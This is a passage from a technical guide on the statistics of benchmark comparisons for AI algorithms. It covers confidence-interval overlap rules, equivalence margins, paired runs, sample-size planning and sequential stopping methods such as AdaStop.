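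Because the result depends heavily on the margin, experimenters should set it before seeing the data and explain their choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five percentage points to compare its best models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of three and seven points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated, for each 90% interval, the smallest margin that would contain it. The paper correctly says that this only rules out differences larger than the calculated value and does not declare equivalence.

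Few papers state a margin. Singh examined 16 claims, from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original. None had a margin declared in advance. Singh says the claims cannot be checked against a standard the claimants set themselves, but does not call any of them false.

Showing that two algorithms are equivalent within a small margin takes a lot of data. For a margin of ±2 points, Singh calculates that a typical comparison needs 1,855 questions if the analysis pairs the answers and 7,722 if it treats them as independent. Both numbers are too low for the stated 80% chance of success, because the formula accounts for failure on only one side of the margin. Knopov and Shvai's version accounts for both sides and raises the numbers by about 39%, to roughly 2,570 and 10,700. Pairing reduces the number of questions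 by the same factor in both versions.

Training runs are much harder to collect than answers. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs each. The score measured how well the model distinguished familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two methods differed by less than 0.006, but the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not establish equivalence (p = 0.33). With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods were exactly equal, raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 12 runs of each. That estimate is very uncertain because the standard deviation came from so few runs.

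## What overlapping and separate intervals show

Many papers plot an interval for each algorithm but none for the difference between them, so readers compare the bars by eye. They often use the **overlap rule**, under which two algorithms count as different only if their 95% intervals do not overlap. If two properly calculated intervals are separate, a direct test will also find a difference. But the difference may still be significant when the intervals overlap, and the reader needs a further calculation to find out.

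### Why intervals can overlap when the difference is significant

Suppose that algorithms A and B have independent runs, and that their means have standard errors s₁ and s₂. With many runs, each interval has two arms of 1.96 standard errors, one on either side of the mean. The intervals separate when the gap between the means is larger than one arm of each put together:

gap > 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂)

A direct test uses the standard error of the difference, so it finds a significant difference when:

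gap > 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

The second threshold is always lower because it uses the standard error of the difference, √(s₁² + s₂²), which is smaller than s₁ + s₂. The square of s₁ + s₂ has the extra term 2s₁s₂. The overlap rule in effect allows for the worst case, where A's mean is far too high and B's is far too low in the same experiment. This rarely happens with independent runs.

In *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*, Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019) prove that two estimates differ significantly if their confidence intervals are separate. They use American commuting times to show that estimates with overlapping intervals can also differ significantly. The average journey to work took 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan. The 90% intervals, 24.20 to 24.82 for Colorado and 23.95 to 24.27 for Michigan, overlap, but the 90% interval for the difference, 0.05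 to 0.75 minutes, excludes zero.

If the standard errors are equal, the intervals separate when the means differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, but the difference is already significant at 2.77. Between these two values, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant. When the true means are equal, the intervals separate in only about 0.56% of experiments, roughly a ninth of the 5% false positive rate of a test with a threshold of 0.05.

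The rule becomes less strict as the standard errors become more unequal:

| Larger standard error divided by the smaller | False positive rate of the overlap rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| One mean known exactly | 5% |

In the last row, one interval has zero width. Both thresholds are then 1.96 times the other interval's standard error, so the overlap rule gives the same result as the test.

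The ten-run comparison of DDPG variants by Colas and colleagues is an example from reinforcement learning. The 95% t interval is 2,913 to 4,467 for the variant with action noise and 4,283 to 6,363 for the one with parameter noise, so the two overlap by 184 points. The means are 1,633 points apart, and the intervals would separate only at a gap of 1,817. Welch's test requires a gap of only 1,213 for significance, so the difference is significant (p = 0.011) despite the overlap.

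Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, describe a survey of Texas schoolchildren's attitudes to bicycle helmets. About 67% of the younger pupils and 42% of the older ones agreed that pupils must wear helmets. The confidence intervals overlapped by 0.3 percentage points, but the difference had a p-value of 0.0099. Their example with groups of 39 and 11 also has overlapping intervals, but it is weaker because its p-value is 0.035 with a t-test that assumes equal spreads and about 0.06 with Welch's test, which does not.

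The choice of test also explains some apparent exceptions to the rule that separate intervals imply a significant difference. In an example from the software company GraphPad, the means are 0 and 3, the standard deviations 1 and 10, and the sample sizes 10 and 100. The intervals are separate, but the reported p-value is 0.35. That value matches the test that assumes equal spread, which is unsuitable when one standard deviation is ten times the other. Welch's test gives 0.005. When 95% t intervals from independent runs are separate, Welch's test always gives a significant result, however few runs there are.

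### Estimating the p-value from a plot

Readers can roughly estimate the p-value for the difference between two independent means from how far their 95% confidence intervals overlap. *Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005) proposed that p is about 0.05 or less if the intervals overlap by no more than half an arm, and about 0.01 or less if they do not overlap at all. If the arms differ in length, the rule uses their average. Cumming (2009) checked the rule for many combinations of sample size and width and found it accurate enough when both samples had at least ten observations and neither interval was more than twice as wide as the other.

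The two DDPG intervals overlap by 184 points, about a fifth of their average arm of 908 points. The p-value should therefore lie between the values for touching intervals and for an overlap of half an arm, and it does.

The table gives two-sided p-values for independent runs when both bars have the same width. The column for five runs uses t intervals.

| What the plot shows | p, many runs | p, five runs each |
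|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals with a gap of half an arm | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 95% intervals that just touch | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 95% intervals that overlap by half an arm | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Each mean at the end of the other's 95% interval | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Standard-error bars that just touch | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Standard-error bars with a gap of one standard error | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Any of these, with paired data | Could be far smaller | Could be far smaller |

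**Separate standard-error bars are not evidence of a difference by the usual standard.** Calling algorithms different whenever these bars separate would give a false positive about 16% of the time, even with many runs. For these bars, Cumming and Finch require a gap of about one standard error and, again, at least ten observations. The minimum is needed because the same gap with five runs gives a p-value of 0.07, as the table shows.

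The half-arm rule is more conservative for 95% t intervals when there are few runs. With five runs each, the separate intervals use a multiplier of 2.78, but the test of the difference uses about 2.31 because it includes the runs of both algorithms. Two intervals of equal width can then overlap by 82% of an arm at p = 0.05. With three runs each, they can overlap by 109%, so each mean lies inside the other's interval. In the earlier example, the intervals for the algorithms with means of 67 and 55 overlap by 60% of an arm, which is inconclusive under the rule, but Welch's test gives p = 0.025.

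A short calculation from the plot is better than either rule:

1. Measure the arm of each 95% interval. For the DDPG variants, these are 777 and 1,040.
2. Square both, add them and take the square root, which gives 1,298.
3. Compare the result with the gap between the means. Here, 1,633 is larger, so the difference is significant.

The same numbers give an approximate interval for the difference of 1,633 ± 1,298, or 335 to 2,931. Welch's interval is slightly narrower, 420 to 2,846. For t intervals from independent runs, the approximation is never narrower than Welch's interval, so it can only err by being too wide.

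Standard-deviation bars need to be read differently from confidence intervals because they do not shrink as runs are added. Suppose two algorithms have 50 runs each and means one standard deviation apart. Bars extending one standard deviation on each side of the mean overlap by half their length, but the t-statistic is 5 and the p-value is below 0.00001.

Cumming also tested the half-arm rule on pass rates, whose intervals have arms of unequal length. The reader then compares the overlap with the average of the two arms that overlap. For example, the intervals for 1 success in 8 and 14 in 27 overlap by half of that average, and the p-value is 0.048. The rule worked even for very small samples, as long as neither of these arms was more than twice the length of the other.

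### Paired runs

For paired data, overlap can be very misleading. Suppose a researcher tests two algorithms on the same five maps:

| Map | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | 71 | 73.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 58 | 59.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 75 | 77 | 2 |
| 5 | 69 | 71 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **67** | **69** | **2** |
| **95% interval** | **58.4 to 75.6** | **60.1 to 77.9** | **1.6 to 2.4** |

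B scored higher on every map by a similar amount, and the paired test gives p = 0.0002. The separate intervals almost coincide, though, so a reader looking only at them would probably see no difference.

Cumming and Finch explain that the half-width of the paired interval can range from almost zero to about twice the length of one arm, depending on the correlation between the scores. The separate bars do not show this correlation, so no rule based on the amount of overlap can work. If the intervals don't overlap, the paired difference is still significant, because its standard error can never exceed s₁ + s₂. This guarantee is of little use when scores are strongly correlated, as is common when language models answer the same questions, because clear differences then often come with heavily overlapping intervals.

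### Comparing an interval with a single number

Papers often report a confidence interval for a new algorithm but show the baseline only as a number or a horizontal line. Whether the comparison is valid depends on where the baseline number comes from.

A 95% confidence interval can be compared directly with a fixed value, such as the 25% that random guessing achieves on four-option questions or a pass mark set in advance. The fixed value has no error of its own, so the comparison doesn't need to allow for a second source of error. As Cumming and Finch point out, any fixed value outside the interval gives a p-value below 0.05.

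If the baseline number is the mean of someone else's runs, it has its own standard error, even if the plot omits it. When the baseline and the new algorithm have equal true means and equal standard errors, and each has many runs, the baseline's mean will lie outside the new algorithm's 95% interval about 17% of the time. The rate is the same when the plot shows both intervals but the reader checks only whether one mean lies outside the other's interval.

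The false positive rate depends on how precise the baseline is. It is 8% if the baseline's standard error is half the new algorithm's, and 38% if it is twice the new algorithm's. The second case could easily happen when researchers run their own algorithm 20 times and copy the baseline from a paper that used five runs. The extra runs narrow the new algorithm's interval but don't reduce the baseline's error, which the plot doesn't show, so they make a false positive more likely.

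Calculating an interval for the difference between a new algorithm and a published baseline requires the baseline's standard deviation and number of runs. Many papers give neither. A reader who assumes that both algorithms have the same standard deviation and number of runs can multiply the half-width of the new algorithm's interval by 1.41 before comparing. For example, if a new agent scores 70 with an interval from 64 to 76, the half-width grows from 6 to 8.5 points, and a baseline of 63 is no longer clearly worse. Running the baseline again is better, particularly because the published result may come from different hardware or a different version of the benchmark.

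### What separate intervals leave open

Separate intervals are good evidence that the true means differ under the conditions of the experiment, but several common claims go further than this.

**Even when intervals are separate, the difference may be too small to matter.** Cumming and Finch advise readers to distinguish practical from statistical significance. Suppose two versions of a function take 1.000 and 1.002 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 10,000 independent timings of each, the intervals are well separated, but hardly any user would care about a 0.2% speed-up. To judge whether a difference matters, the reader has to compare the confidence interval for the difference with the smallest improvement that would justify switching.

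**Even when the intervals are separate, the better algorithm may lose many individual runs.** With 100 runs each and normally distributed results with equal spread, two intervals can separate when the means are only 0.4 standard deviations apart. A random run of the better algorithm would then beat a random run of the other about 61% of the time. For the two DDPG variants, whose intervals overlap, the figure would be about 82% if their returns were normally distributed.

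With skewed scores, the algorithm with the higher mean can lose most comparisons between single runs. Suppose A scores 9 in 80% of runs and 20 in the rest, and B always scores close to 10. A's true mean is 11.2, and with 200 runs its interval would typically be about 10.6 to 11.8, entirely above B's. But B wins 80% of the single-run comparisons, and a user who can only train once may well prefer it.

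**The result may not hold for other tasks or settings.** If researchers tuned their own algorithm carefully but ran the baseline with its default settings, more seeds will only make the comparison of those two configurations more precise. The baseline might win with equal tuning. The DDPG result applies to Half-Cheetah with the settings that Colas and colleagues used. Testing whether one algorithm is better in general requires experiments that vary the tasks and repeat the tuning for both algorithms.

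**The intervals may be too narrow.** Whether separate intervals guarantee a significant difference depends on how the intervals were computed. With three runs each, two 95% percentile bootstrap intervals separate whenever all three runs of one algorithm beat all three of the other. If the algorithms are equal, this happens in two of the 20 possible orderings, so the false positive rate is 10%, far above the 0.56% that the overlap rule should have. Three-run intervals that use 1.96 instead of the t multiplier separate at least 5% of the time when the algorithms are equal. Pooling repeated attempts at the same problems can also make intervals too narrow for claims about new problems.

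### Intervals designed for comparison by eye

Since readers will compare the bars anyway, some statisticians have proposed bars for which the overlap rule works. Said (2014), in *Independent t-tests and the 83% confidence interval*, gives a short derivation. If the two standard errors are equal, the smallest significant gap between the means is 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors. For the bars to just touch at this gap, each arm must be half as long, 1.386 standard errors. For a normal distribution, this is an 83.4% confidence interval.

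The idea is much older. In *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, Goldstein and Healy (1995) wanted readers to be able to compare any schools they chose in a published table of school performance. Their intervals keep the average false positive rate across such comparisons at the required level. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003) made a similar case for confidence intervals of about 84%.

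Simulations support the figure. *Contrasting Diversity Values* drew pairs of samples from the same skewed distribution 10,000 times and counted how often their intervals overlapped. The 84% intervals overlapped in 95.4% of cases, close to the intended 95%. The 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of cases, so they failed to overlap in 0.5%, close to the calculated error rate of 0.56%. These results are for one of 48 sets of conditions, and 84% was the best choice in almost all of them. The paper recommends 94% intervals to imitate a test with a threshold of 0.01.

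The right level hardly changes when there are few runs. For two algorithms with the same spread and the same number of runs, t intervals need a level of about 82% with five runs each and 81% with three. Unequal standard errors are a bigger problem. If one standard error is three times the other, two 83.4% intervals fail to overlap about 8% of the time when the true means are equal. As one standard error shrinks to zero, the rate approaches 17%. Plotting 84% intervals next to a baseline number that has no interval is therefore especially risky.

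Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, calls the ordinary overlap rule a "myth" because it does not hold for any conventional type of error bar. Corotto recommends plotting comparative intervals, whose mathematics goes back to John Tukey, alongside or instead of the usual bars. When two algorithms have similar spreads, each bar extends from its mean by half the smallest significant difference. In the example with means of 67 and 55, the smallest significant difference is 10.05 points, so the bars extend 5.0 points each way, from 62 to 72 and from 50 to 60. The two-point gap between them is also the lower end of the interval for the difference between the means (2 to 22).

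The main drawback is that **readers are likely to mistake these bars for 95% intervals**. Cumming considers this a serious objection, because few readers will remember that the bars mean something else, even if the caption explains it. They would think the means are known more precisely than they are. In the example, the comparative bar for the first algorithm is 10 points wide, while its 95% interval is 17. A reader who knows the half-arm rule would also wrongly treat a difference as significant when the comparative bars overlap by half an arm. With many runs and equal standard errors, 83.4% intervals with that much overlap give a p-value of about 0.14.

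Another type is useful when every algorithm is compared with one baseline. Wright and colleagues describe a method by Almond and colleagues, in which the baseline keeps its ordinary 95% interval and the other bars take up the rest of the smallest significant gap. The arm of each algorithm's "comparison interval" is:

1.96 × √(s₀² + s₁²) − 1.96 × s₀

Here s₀ is the standard error of the baseline and s₁ is that of the algorithm. If the two are equal, each arm of the bar is only 0.81 standard errors long. The bar overlaps the baseline's interval exactly when the difference is not significant, even if the standard errors are very unequal. However, the bars cannot be used to compare the other algorithms with each other. They are also not confidence intervals, so an algorithm with a tiny bar may have a very uncertain mean.

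John Sall's circles use ordinary 95% intervals. Each circle is centred on a mean, and its radius is the arm of the interval. If two circles cross at right angles, the p-value is 0.05. If they cross at a smaller angle or do not meet, it is lower. When they cross at right angles, the two radii and the line between the means form the right-angled triangle from the derivation, so the method also works for unequal standard errors. Cumming reports that the statistics program JMP draws these circles. They take up a lot of space, though, and most readers of benchmark papers have never seen them.

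*VizTest* (2025), an R package, searches for a confidence level at which the overlap between a plot's intervals agrees with the results of tests. The researcher first tests all the differences by a suitable method. This follows Armstrong and Poirier's proposal, in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, to separate the tests from the drawing. Some plots may have no level that works for every pair, and the level can change from one figure to the next.

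### Intervals with a guarantee for the overlap test

All these methods assume that the means are approximately normal. Mathieu (2025), in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals*, drops this assumption for scores with a known minimum and maximum, such as pass rates. The method builds its intervals from e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. Each interval contains every possible mean against which the evidence from the scores stays below a limit. Mathieu also proves upper bounds on the errors of the overlap test: declaring a difference when there is none, missing a real one, and naming the wrong algorithm as better.

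Mathieu simulated 5,000 experiments with 1,000 scores for each algorithm, using 90% intervals. When both algorithms succeeded half the time, the intervals separated in only 0.1% of the experiments, well below the proven limit of 4% for each direction. When one algorithm succeeded 50% of the time and the other 60%, the intervals separated in 85% of the experiments. An ordinary test with a significance threshold of 0.05 would detect this difference about 99% of the time.

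A second version lets researchers check the intervals after each new score. They can stop when the intervals are separate, or when both lie within a range narrow enough to accept that the means are about equal. Ordinary intervals would produce more false positives if checked this way, but these remain valid under repeated checks. In the simulation with two equal success rates, reaching a decision took about 3,100 scores on average.

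That is far more training runs than most reinforcement-learning studies can do. Mathieu also applied the first version to Atari results from Agarwal and colleagues, with 275 scores for most algorithms. The bound on the chance of missing a real difference was 100%, which guarantees nothing. The scores came from different games, so the test also treated runs on easy and hard games as one sample. Mathieu acknowledges that a direct test of two samples is more powerful and recommends the method mainly for informal use where presentation matters. It is best suited to bounded scores that take little compute to produce, and it covers only one pair of algorithms at a time.

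### How researchers misread error bars

In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to move two means with error bars on a website until they judged the difference to be just significant at p < 0.05. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had serious misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance. They did not distinguish adequately between confidence intervals and standard-error bars, although standard-error bars are only about half as long. Many also overlooked whether the means were independent or came from repeated measurements of the same people.

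The participants chose to respond and worked in other fields, so the results do not show how common these mistakes are among AI researchers. But the participants were published authors with experience of such plots, and there is no obvious reason why readers of benchmark papers would do better.

Cumming, Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, found more than 60 articles in health science journals that mistakenly treated touching 95% intervals as equivalent to p = 0.05. A recent guide for ecologists, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, still lists this mistake among false interpretations.

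### The overlap rule as a cautious screen

It can be reasonable to use the overlap rule on purpose, because benchmark intervals often leave out sources of variation, such as the machine or the choice of test data, and the true uncertainty is then larger than the bars show. If the real standard errors were 41% larger than the reported ones, a direct test with a threshold of 0.05 would give false positives 17% of the time, and the overlap rule 5% of the time. The extra strictness also gives some protection when a reader compares several pairs of algorithms, a problem that a later section covers.

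The overlap rule's strictness makes it miss many real differences. If a direct test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the overlap rule has only about a 51% chance when the standard errors are equal, so it needs more runs to match the direct test. Its false positive rate also varies needlessly, from 0.56% when the standard errors are equal to nearly 5% when they are very unequal. A cautious experimenter can instead test the difference directly with a threshold of 0.01 or 0.005, which keeps the error rate at a known level and can take advantage of paired data.

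The rule is therefore more useful to readers who have only the plot. They can accept separate intervals as evidence of a difference if the caption names a sound method, and they can do the calculation with the two arms if the intervals overlap.

The rule is not cautious for showing that two algorithms perform equally well. A paper may state that a method is "on par" with one that needs more compute because their intervals overlap. Collecting less data widens the intervals and makes this conclusion easier to reach. In the example above, two algorithms with a real difference would have overlapping intervals almost half the time. A claim of equal performance needs an equivalence test.

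## Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how much results vary from run to run and on what the experimenter wants to claim. An experimenter needs enough runs for a reasonably narrow confidence interval when reporting how well one algorithm performs, and enough for a good chance of detecting the difference when claiming that it beats another.

### Runs for a chosen precision

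The half-width of a 95% interval is about 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of runs. Solving for the number of runs gives:

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / half-width)²

Take the algorithm from the earlier examples, whose five runs had a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 6.9. To know its true mean to within 3 points:

1. 1.96 × 6.9 / 3 = 4.51.
2. The square is 20.3, which rounds up to 21 runs.
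3. The t multiplier is slightly larger than 1.96, which adds about two runs, so the answer is **23 runs**.

A half-width of 1.5 points would take 84 runs. An interval of the same width for the difference between two algorithms needs about twice as many runs of each, because both means have sampling error. With the same standard deviation, a half-width of 3 points for the difference takes 42 runs per algorithm.

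With 23 runs, the half-width may still exceed 3, because the standard deviation of the new runs will differ from 6.9 by chance. The interval will be wider than planned in a little under half of experiments with 23 runs, and in less than 20% of those with 28.

Pass rates are easier to plan for because the standard deviation of a pass/fail result cannot exceed 0.5. A half-width of five percentage points requires at most about 380 independent attempts, and three points requires at most about 1,060.

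### Runs for the smallest difference worth detecting

To plan a comparison, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference that would matter, such as the gain that would justify switching to a slower algorithm. The formula uses d, which is this difference divided by the standard deviation of single runs. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, each algorithm needs:

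n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or **about 16 / d²**

The 1.96 in the brackets is how many standard errors the observed gap must be from zero to be significant. The 0.84 allows for chance variation, because the observed gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one in 20% of experiments. For the difference to be significant in the other 80%, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With n runs per algorithm, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, and solving for n gives the formula.

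| True difference (d) | Runs per algorithm, formula | Runs per algorithm, t-test | Runs for an 80% chance of separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 394 | 653 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 105 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 26 | 41 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The t-test needs slightly more runs than the formula because it has to estimate the standard deviation. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 90% takes about a third more runs. Using the stricter threshold of 0.01, which Colas and colleagues recommend when the shape of the distribution is uncertain, takes about 50% more.

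If the experimenter can pair the scores, the formula becomes 16 × (1 − r) / d² pairs, where r is the correlation between the paired scores. With d = 0.5 and r = 0.5, that is about 32 pairs, or 34 with the t-test, compared with 64 independent runs of each algorithm.

Using too few runs also exaggerates the differences that turn out to be significant. With five runs per algorithm, a difference is significant only if it is at least about 1.5 times the observed standard deviation. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it roughly threefold or more.

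### The extra runs that the overlap rule requires

The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed per algorithm if readers accept a difference only when the 95% intervals don't overlap. With equal standard errors, the intervals separate when the observed gap between the means exceeds 3.92 standard errors of a single mean. The observed gap has a standard deviation of 1.41 standard errors, so an 80% chance of separation requires a true gap of 3.92 + 0.84 × 1.41 = 5.11 standard errors. The standard error of a mean is 1/√n standard deviations, so each algorithm needs 5.11² / d², or about 26 / d², runs, where d is the true gap in standard deviations.

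A number of runs that gives a test 80% power still leaves the separate confidence intervals overlapping about half the time. For them to be separate 80% of the time, you need two thirds more runs, plus about two more if you use t intervals. Plotting the interval for the difference avoids this problem without any extra runs.

### Using a pilot study

The formulas need a standard deviation, which usually comes from a small pilot study or from published results. The two DDPG variants that Colas and colleagues compared in 2018 show how this works. Their pilot had five runs of each variant:

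| Variant | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Action noise | 3,523 | 1,341 |
| Parameter noise | 4,905 | 990 |

The typical standard deviation is √((1,341² + 990²) / 2) = 1,179, so the observed difference of 1,382 corresponds to d = 1.17.

The researchers calculated that they would have a 51% chance of missing a true difference of this size with five runs each and a 19% chance with ten, so they chose ten.

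That calculation was for a one-sided test, which looks for an improvement in only one direction and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. It is legitimate if the experimenter decides on the direction before seeing any results. But the p-value of 0.10 that the paper reports for the pilot is two-sided. With a two-sided test, the chance of detecting the difference is only a little over a third with five runs and about 70% with ten. **Reaching 80% takes about 13 runs each.**

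Planning for the difference observed in the pilot is also risky. Five runs of each variant gave an interval from −364 to 3,128, so the true difference could easily have been half the observed 1,382. Detecting that would take about 47 runs of each. Planning for the smallest difference that matters in practice is safer, because that difference does not depend on chance variation in the pilot.

The standard deviation estimated from a small pilot is unreliable. Colas and colleagues give an example with a five-run pilot and a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations. With the correct standard deviation, a one-sided test needs 17 runs of each algorithm to detect the difference 80% of the time. If the pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, the calculation gives only seven runs, which would detect the difference about 48% of the time.

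The standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed scores is about 6% too low on average. It is at least 40% too low in about one in six pilots of a single algorithm, and in about 6% of pilots when the estimate combines five runs of each algorithm.

Underestimating the standard deviation is worse than overestimating it, because it leads to an experiment too small to detect a difference. The five runs with a standard deviation of 6.9 are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 4.1 to 19.8. A half-width of 3 points would therefore take between 10 and 170 runs.

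Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs of each algorithm, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. Many researchers can't run a pilot that large, and when the difference to detect is large, the pilot would need more runs than the main experiment. Researchers can often take the standard deviation from published runs instead. For example, Agarwal and colleagues released 100 runs per game for six algorithms on the Atari 100k benchmark.

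Pilot runs can count towards the final total if the experimenter used them only to estimate the spread. Including them then raises the false positive rate only slightly. Using the difference between the algorithms in the pilot to decide whether to continue is more harmful, as explained later in this section.

### Measured requirements

#### One task

Colas and colleagues (2019) simulated how often each test detects differences of various sizes. They recommend about 100 runs per algorithm for d = 0.5, about 20 for d = 1 and five to ten for d = 2, while the formula with the t correction gives 64, 17 and 6. Their numbers are higher mainly because they tested only a few sample sizes. For d = 0.5 and normal scores, Welch's test had a power of 69% with 50 runs and 94% with 100, and they tested no sizes in between.

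The formula also worked well for real scores. The researchers shifted their SAC and TD3 scores from Half-Cheetah to create differences of a known size. For d = 1, Welch's test had a power of 59% with 10 runs and 88% with 20, close to the 55% and 86% for normally distributed scores.

The actual difference between SAC and TD3 was 0.93 standard deviations. According to the paper, tests that compare means need 10 to 15 runs to detect it with 80% power, but the formula gives about 19. They probably disagree because two pairs of columns in the paper's results are swapped. The columns labelled as t-tests show zero power with two runs, but in all the other results only the rank-based tests do. With the correct labels, Welch's test reaches 78% power at 15 runs and 84% at 20, which is close to the formula.

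The paper also states that five runs would be enough only if the difference were three to four times larger than this one, but its own simulations suggest that a little over twice as large would be enough. With five runs, Welch's test had a power of 75% on the SAC and TD3 scores for a shift of two standard deviations.

Skewed scores can change the number of runs needed. When both algorithms' score distributions had the same skewed shape and d was 0.5, the Mann-Whitney test reached 80% power with 30 runs, while Welch's test reached only 54%. This advantage is useful only if the two distributions have the same shape.

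#### Many tasks

Agarwal and colleagues trained their algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of these runs to see how much the summary scores varied. **The median score across games required closer to 50 to 100 runs per game**, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers in the field believed were enough. Each run took three to five hours on a graphics processor, so 50 runs of one algorithm on each game would take 160 to 270 days of processor time.

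They also tested how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement by comparing two sets of runs of the algorithm SPR, with all the scores in one set raised by a fixed percentage. With the median, reliably detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took 100. When they left the scores unchanged, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs, so choosing a different summary statistic can save more compute than changing the statistical test.

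The same data show why a non-significant result from a few runs means little. SPR's improvement over the older algorithm DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but became significant with more runs.

#### Language models

*ReasonBENCH* covers 12 language models and 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or searching through its answers) on six benchmarks, with 30 runs of each combination. The median width of the 95% intervals, from end to end, fell as follows:

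| Runs | Reasoning strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 5 points | About 5 points |
| 10 | 2.28 points | 3.19 points |
| 30 | 1.70 points | 1.85 points |

Going from 10 runs to 30 should narrow a confidence interval by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The models' intervals narrowed by almost exactly that much, and the strategies' intervals narrowed by less. The intervals at three runs are probably too narrow because they come from a bootstrap.

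The paper justifies its 30 runs with a power analysis. It first calculates that, with five runs per system, a test can detect a five-point difference with 90% power only if the standard deviation is at most about 2.1 points. It then assumes a true standard deviation of 4 points and finds that nine runs are enough to show that this exceeds 2.1, and therefore that five runs per system are too few. Detecting the five-point difference with 90% power takes about 15 runs per system. With 30 runs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three points.

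*ReasonBENCH* also shows how unreliable it is to compare systems on a single run of each. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat the rival it was compared with in 77% of comparisons between single runs. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to d = 1.04, so confirming the difference would take about 16 runs of each strategy. In the same analysis, the better of two models won 88% of such comparisons, so by the same calculation about seven runs of each model would be needed.

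### Adding runs until a difference appears

Many experimenters start with a few runs, test for a difference, and add more runs if the result is not significant. If they keep testing at the 0.05 threshold, the false positive rate rises with each test. A false positive ends the experiment, so later runs cannot correct it, while a nonsignificant result leads to another test that could produce a false positive.

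The table shows the chance that two algorithms that perform equally well will differ significantly in at least one look at the results. The values are accurate if the looks are equally spaced and there are enough runs for the normal approximation to hold.

| Number of looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If an experimenter keeps adding runs and testing until the difference is significant, with no limit on the number of runs, the false-positive rate approaches 100%, because the gap between the means will eventually exceed 1.96 standard errors. An experimenter who tests a five-run pilot, adds five more runs of each algorithm and tests all ten has already had two chances of a false positive.

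Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the difference, because the experiment ends when the gap happens to be large. An ordinary 95% interval calculated at that point contains the true difference less than 95% of the time.

It is safer to stop when the interval is narrow enough. Its width depends on the spread of the scores, not on which algorithm is ahead, so this rule does not favour false differences. Coverage is still slightly too low, because the experiment tends to stop when the estimated spread happens to be small.

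Experimenters can also look at the data several times if they use a stricter significance threshold for each look. Medical researchers often do this so that they can end a clinical trial early. With five planned looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Experimenters have to fix the number of looks in advance and should report it in the paper.

### AdaStop

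Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *AdaStop*. They had found that of 18 papers at a 2022 machine-learning conference that used the MuJoCo simulated-robot tasks, 11 based their comparisons on only three to five runs and just three used more than ten. AdaStop, which relies on the permutation test, runs the algorithms in batches and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

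For two algorithms, it works as follows:

1. **Set the limits.** The experimenter chooses the batch size, the maximum number of batches and the overall false positive rate. With five runs per batch, six batches and 5%, each algorithm gets at most 30 runs.
2. **Run the first batch** of five runs per algorithm and calculate the gap between the two totals.
3. **Shuffle the labels.** There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five. Swapping the groups does not change the size of the gap, so there are 126 different divisions.
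4. **Compare the real gap with the shuffled ones.** The 5% is spread over six looks, which allows 0.83% for the first. Since 0.83% of 126 is just over 1, only the largest possible gap counts. AdaStop therefore stops after the first batch only if all five runs of one algorithm beat all five of the other.
5. **Otherwise, run another batch.** The test now uses all ten runs of each algorithm and shuffles the labels separately within each batch. It leaves out any shuffle that would already have ended the experiment at the first look. The total allowance rises to 1.67%, including whatever the first look did not use.
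6. **Repeat** until the gap is large enough or the sixth batch is finished. If the gap is still too small, the test has not found a difference.

The allowances add up to at most 5%, so the overall false positive rate stays within that limit whenever the experiment stops. If there are too many possible shuffles, AdaStop uses a random sample of 10,000.

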